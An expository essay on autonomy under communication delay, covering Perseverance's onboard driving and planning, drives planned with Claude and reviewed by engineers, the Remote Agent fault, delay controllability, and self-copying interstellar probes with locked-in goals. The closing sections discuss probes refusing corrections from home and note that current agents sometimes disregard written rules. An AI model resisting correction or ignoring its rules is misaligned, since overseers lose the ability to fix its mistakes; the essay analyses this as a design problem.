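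Signals could cross between the planets dozens of times a day, so travel time alone doesn't explain such a long cycle. The planners also need hours to study the terrain and write the commands, and the rover doesn't have enough power to stay awake waiting for a message. Reich and Chien (2025) note in *Trusted Autonomy on Mars* that the rover uses more power than it produces whenever it is awake, so it naps throughout the day.

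A parked rover can wait much longer than a day. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Perseverance mission suspended operations for twelve days when a wildfire near JPL forced the laboratory to close in January 2025. The rover was not in anyone's way during that time, whereas taxis left in traffic for twelve days would have caused serious disruption.

In 2009 the Mars rover Spirit drove into a sand trap and never got out. Perseverance has to notice some dangers itself as it drives, because a warning from Earth would arrive after its wheels had sunk in.

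### What Perseverance decides for itself

People on Earth still choose the goals and the limits, and software on the rover fills in much of the rest:

| Matter | Decided on Earth | Decided on the rover |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | Waypoints and areas to keep out of | The path around obstacles between waypoints |
| Work | Which activities to attempt, and rules for their timing and order | When each activity starts |
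| Energy | How much the battery must keep in reserve | When to sleep, wake up and heat the motors |

Perseverance's driving software, AutoNav, builds a map of the ground ahead from pairs of camera images and picks a safe path while the rover is moving. According to JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA's Perseverance Do More Science on Mars*, AutoNav got the rover through a boulder field about half a kilometre wide in roughly a third of the time other NASA rovers would have needed.

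How much of Perseverance's driving counts as autonomous depends on the definition. Maimone and colleagues put the share at over 90%, but their breakdown by driving mode, which runs to December 2025, shows that the rover steered around obstacles by itself for 75% of the distance and followed the path from Earth for 23%. The higher figure probably includes stretches where the software assessed the terrain but couldn't change the route. In *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars*, Verma, Maimone and colleagues (2023) say only that AutoNav had "evaluated" 88% of the first 17.7 km. Even the 75% figure is far above the 6.2% that IEEE Spectrum's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026) gives for the older rover Curiosity.

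In October 2026, Perseverance broke the record for the longest distance driven on another world, reaching 45.22 km (Gough 2026). The main obstacle to longer drives without help is that the rover gradually loses track of where it is. People on Earth used to find its position by comparing its pictures with a map, which took a full exchange of messages between the planets (Universe Today, *NASA Let AI Drive The Perseverance Rover For Two Days*). On February 2, 2026, the rover made this comparison itself for the first time, matching five pairs of images taken after a 159-metre drive to a map made from orbit.

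The calculation ran on a fast commercial processor not built to withstand radiation, and engineers had found at least 46 faulty cells in its memory. They made the software avoid those cells and repeat the calculation until two answers agreed to within about 10 centimetres. The first attempt failed with a memory error, but the next two matched, so the rover accepted the new position without needing approval from Earth.

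A second program, the Onboard Planner, has controlled the rover's schedule since October 5, 2023. Before that, operators gave every activity a fixed start time and allowed extra time in case it ran long. Suppose three activities usually take 40 minutes each but sometimes take an hour. A fixed schedule has to reserve three hours, although the rover usually needs only two. The planner can start each activity as soon as the previous one ends and let the rover sleep for the hour saved. It also makes a new schedule when an activity fails or the rover wakes up.

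*Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026) reports that the autonomous planning system on Mars revises its schedule about 16 times a day on average. Planners on Earth could not do this with one planning cycle a day. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reports a gain in scientific productivity of more than 10%, which is useful but modest. Much of the value of a day on Mars evidently still depends on choices that people make on Earth.

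JPL introduced the planner cautiously. Work on it began in 2016, and testing began in October 2021, after the rover had spent months working with fixed schedules. Engineers could therefore turn plans that had run on Mars into tests for the new software. They couldn't test every possible day, because any activity may end early, late or not at all, and each outcome leads to a different schedule. Instead, they tested individual abilities and released them in stages. JPL left many of the planner's abilities switched off for good, partly because every new way of working would have burdened the operators, so how much the rover decides depends on what its operators can manage as well as on what its software can do.

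### After a fault

When a drive goes wrong in a way the software can't handle, Perseverance stops, and people on Earth have to solve the problem. The planner can reschedule other activities in the meantime, but it doesn't work out a new way to climb a slippery hill.

In autumn 2024 the rover came to such a hill on its way out of the crater. The slope had looked easy, but the wheels slipped so much that several drives stopped early. Rover planners noticed rocks showing through on the northern side and guessed that the ground there would be firmer. They had the rover cross the slope sideways and backwards to reach that side, and it eventually got to the top. At a later site, the rover slipped by more than 94%, so its wheels turned but barely moved it forward, and the scientists chose another target.

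A few weeks after the climb, the rover stopped again, this time because the ground was too smooth. Perseverance measures its progress by tracking features in its camera images, and two drives stopped on a 75-metre stretch that had hardly any. The method worked 99.83% of the time over the whole mission, but 42% of its failures occurred on this stretch.

For the third attempt, on December 3, 2024, planners switched off the usual rule that stopped the rover after such failures and let it continue as long as it could confirm its progress at least once every 20 metres. The rover's designers had calculated that it could still free itself after spinning its wheels in place for 20 metres, and the ground was firm. The measurements kept failing for the first 26 metres of the drive and then recovered. The new rule worked like an action budget measured in metres, based on how much wheel-spinning the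 rover could recover from.

Limits can also be too strict. When Perseverance landed, its software did not allow autonomous driving on slopes steeper than 16 degrees, a limit based on a test rover's poor performance in pure sand. In spring 2024, steep or rocky ground prevented all autonomous driving for about two months. A team then ran simulations and relaxed some of the limits. In 2021, the rover's robotic arm stopped because a force exceeded its limit by one newton, roughly the weight of an apple. Engineers found that the limit was lower than necessary and raised it.

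A false alarm on Mars delays a rover by at least a day, since people have to find out what happened before it can continue. Recovering from a slip during drilling often takes one or more Martian days. Operators sometimes accept the risk of such a delay. In July 2025, scientists wanted to grind into a small rock that might roll. The engineers concluded that the drill might stop but that the rover was in no danger, so they went ahead. Without a safe fallback they trusted, they would have had to refuse. The rock did start to move and the arm stopped, but it had already ground deep enough.

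### The drives planned with Claude

On December 8 and 10, 2025, Perseverance followed routes planned by Anthropic's Claude. Claude ran on Earth, although the press called these the first AI-driven trips on Mars. It did part of the job that rover planners normally do, and engineers checked its work before sending anything to the rover.

Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes how Claude planned the drive. JPL's engineers gave Claude data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude then studied images taken from orbit, built a route from ten-metre segments, and criticised and revised its draft. It wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a format NASA developed for earlier rovers. According to JPL, Claude also had data on the slope of the ground and identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples.

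The engineers ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables, including its expected position along the route. They also reviewed the plan themselves and made small changes. The drivers adjusted the route where it passed between sand ripples, because ground-level images that Claude hadn't seen showed the ripples more clearly than the orbital images did.

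The rover drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 metres on the second. AutoNav still chose the exact path between Claude's waypoints, and planners could replay the drive to see why it chose that path over others (JPL, *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars*).

Two successful drives don't show how often Claude's routes would fail without review, especially since people corrected the routes beforehand. The correction near the ripples also shows why simulation isn't enough. A simulation can only test a route against its map, while a person with a better picture could spot a hazard that the map leaves out.

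The engineers estimated that Claude could halve the time it takes to plan a route. This use of AI suits a Mars mission because the long command cycle leaves time for a thorough check, and rejecting a plan does no harm. Engineers would probably have caught the PocketOS agent's mistake if they had tested its command on a copy overnight before it ran. By August 2026, NASA was testing an AI tool for preparing routes (Loupia, 2026, *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars*).

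### Repairing Remote Agent from Earth

Checks before launch don't catch every fault in autonomous software. In May 1999, NASA let a program called Remote Agent run Deep Space 1, a probe built to test new technology. The operations team handed over control with a single command. *The Remote Agent Experiment* (Garret, 2012) puts the probe about 60 million miles away, so a signal took more than five minutes to reach it.

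Remote Agent worked from goals, such as spending an hour a day working out the probe's position and running the engine for at most 12 hours. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) explains how the program turned such goals into commands. Finding the position required pictures of asteroids, and the camera had to point at an asteroid to take one, so a planner scheduled a turn first. An executive then broke the plan into individual commands. A third component compared the probe's sensor readings with a model of how its parts should behave, to diagnose failures and suggest repairs. If a failure ruined the plan, the probe would stay in a safe state while the planner made a new one.

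Remote Agent ran well for most of a day and dealt with a simulated instrument failure. On the morning of May 18, the team on Earth noticed that it hadn't told the engine to shut down at the expected time (SpaceDaily 1999). Parts of the program were still working, but the part that issued commands had stopped.

The fault was in how its processes waited for each other. In simplified form, one process checked for a signal from another, found none and prepared to sleep until one arrived. The signal came after the check but before the process had started waiting, so the process missed it and went to sleep. This gap lasted a tiny fraction of a second inside a single computer, which made the fault very hard to trigger in tests. Two years earlier, a check of part of the software had found an error of exactly the same form.

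The team quickly found the cause and worked around it, and Remote Agent met all its objectives by May 21. The harm was limited because an ion engine pushes so gently that a few extra hours of thrust can be corrected later. The team also knew when the engine was supposed to stop. Without an expected time, the silence would have looked like normal operation, as it might with a subagent in Sydney that had lost its link. Remote Agent could also take direct commands, and the ordinary control software was still on board. An autonomous system is much easier to repair from far away if there is a simpler system underneath that still accepts commands.

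Garret calls the experiment a resounding technical success but a political disaster. Planning software later ran an Earth-orbiting satellite for more than 12 years, but no such software ran a rover on Mars until 2023.

### Testing whether a plan can survive late news

Engineers can sometimes calculate before launch whether a plan will work despite a delay. In the MIT thesis *Multi-agent coordination under limited communication*, Bhargava (2020) introduces a test for this called delay controllability. A plan is delay-controllable if an agent that learns about each step only after a given delay can still meet every deadline, however long the uncertain steps take within their stated limits.

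Suppose a rover drills for between 30 and 60 minutes, and a spacecraft in orbit has to photograph the dust between 5 and 15 minutes after the drilling ends. If the spacecraft learns immediately that the drilling has ended, it can wait five minutes and take the picture. If the news takes 15 minutes to reach the spacecraft, it can still take the picture as soon as the news arrives.

With a delay of 20 minutes, the news always comes too late, so the spacecraft has to pick a time for the picture in advance. The picture must come no earlier than minute 65 if the drilling takes 60 minutes, but no later than minute 45 if it takes 30. No time satisfies both conditions, so the plan isn't controllable.

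| Delay of the news | Drilling takes 30 to 60 minutes | Drilling takes 30 to 40 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| None | Works | Works |
| 15 minutes | Works | Works |
| 20 minutes | Can fail | Works, with the picture at minute 45 |

The last column shows that no communication is needed if the drill is predictable enough. A fixed time works with any delay, or even with no link, as long as the uncertainty about the drilling is no larger than the ten-minute window for the picture. The designers could also widen the window or let the rover signal the orbiter directly instead of through Earth.

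Real plans have too many such steps to check by hand, but Bhargava proves that a computer can check them in a reasonable time. The thesis also gives a method for choosing when agents should communicate if sending messages takes significant resources, and extends the test to delays that vary. This extension matters in space because the distance between Earth and Mars changes and relay spacecraft pass overhead only at certain times.

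The test's result is only as reliable as the limits engineers put in. If they specify that drilling takes at most an hour, but the rock starts to roll, the guarantee no longer applies. A designer can use the test to identify which decisions can safely stay with the centre in foreseen conditions, but the agent still needs a fallback for unforeseen ones.

### Probes that nobody can call back

Any news from Earth that reaches a probe at another star is years old. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg examined an extreme case of interstellar travel in *Eternity in six hours* (2013), a paper on why humans see no sign of aliens. They assume that a future civilisation could automate mining and manufacturing well enough to take apart Mercury and surround the Sun with solar collectors. The civilisation would use the energy to launch small probes at other galaxies. Each probe would land, build copies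 of itself from local material and send those on to other stars. They estimate that about six hours of the Sun's output could power the launches, and that probes travelling at 99% of the speed of light could reach about four billion galaxies.

The paper is mainly about energy and engineering, but the project would succeed only if the copies kept to the original plan for millions or billions of years with almost no instructions.

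A correction sent after a probe can overtake it, because signals travel faster. If the probe flies a distance of D light years at a fraction v of the speed of light, the senders have

D × (1/v − 1) years

after launch to send a correction that arrives before the probe does. For two destinations, this gives:

| Speed of the probe | Nearest star, 4.2 light years | Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years |
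|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 4.2 years | 2.5 million years |
| 80% | About a year | 625,000 years |
| 99% | 15 days | 25,000 years |

A probe's makers have more time to send a correction that reaches it before it arrives if the probe is slower or its target is farther away. The extra time helps only with mistakes they can discover at home. If a mistake appears only when the probe reaches the nearest star, its makers learn of it 4.2 years later, and their answer takes another 4.2 years. Copies of the probe that left the star at 99% of light speed in the meantime could stay ahead of the correction for up to 840 years if they didn't stop. Because the universe is expanding, signals from home would eventually be unable to reach many of the farthest galaxies, leaving any probes there permanently cut off from them.

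Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that AI systems could nevertheless keep the same goals for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years. Unlike people, who die and leave successors who disagree with them, software can be copied exactly. A system can compare several copies and restore any that differ from the majority, much as Perseverance accepts a position only when two calculations agree.

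The protection grows quickly with the number of copies. Suppose a description of the goals takes up a billion bits, and each bit in each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in any year. Once a year, the system compares the copies and restores each bit to the majority value:

| Number of copies | Expected wrong bits after a billion years |
|---|---|
| 3 | 3 million |
| 5 | 10 |
| 7 | 0.00004 |

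These figures assume that the copies fail independently. Finnveden and colleagues add that storing copies far apart would protect them from local disasters. Because a text can't settle every case, they also suggest preserving whole minds, or AI systems that understand the original intention, and consulting them when a question comes up. They claim that such stability is possible, but only if people first learn to build AI systems that reliably pursue the goals they are given.

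Exact copying prevents one kind of drift, but a probe also has to learn about its surroundings, and what it learns may change how it behaves even if the file with its goals stays intact. Restoring the probe regularly to its original state would undo such changes but also erase useful knowledge. The designers would have to decide in advance which lessons a probe may keep, without knowing what it will find.

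Probes with the same goal can also act differently. Suppose every probe has orders to leave living things alone, and two of them find chemical systems that copy themselves but don't resemble life on Earth. One probe decides that its system is alive, and the other builds a factory on top of the one it found. Both consulted the same preserved adviser, but they had collected different evidence, which they could compare only after years of delay. The two agents that read "old files" differently had the same problem, but here no central controller is close enough to notice it.

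Perhaps the most serious objection is that error correction also preserves mistakes in the original. If the makers described their goals badly, every copy has the same flaw, so comparing the copies won't reveal it. Knight Capital made its trouble worse in a similar way when it left all eight servers running the faulty version. Today's agents sometimes disregard written rules within minutes, so a design based on them would spread that fault too.

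The makers could let the probes accept corrections from home, but this conflicts with keeping the goals fixed. Whoever controlled the channel could change what the probes do. After a million years, that might be a thief or a distant descendant with other values, or there might be nobody controlling it. A probe that refused every change would be safe from the thief and the descendant, but it would also ignore genuine corrections.

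Limits on copying would avoid part of this problem because they need no message. A probe could stop after building ten copies, or wait at its first star until a signed permission arrived from home. For the nearest star, the wait would be about eight years, which is very little in a project meant to last for billions. For Andromeda it would be five million years, and a rival's probes might arrive first. The makers would also have to decide how the probe should treat silence. If silence counts as a refusal, the project ends when the civilisation at home does, but if it counts as consent after some fixed time, the limit only postpones the copying.
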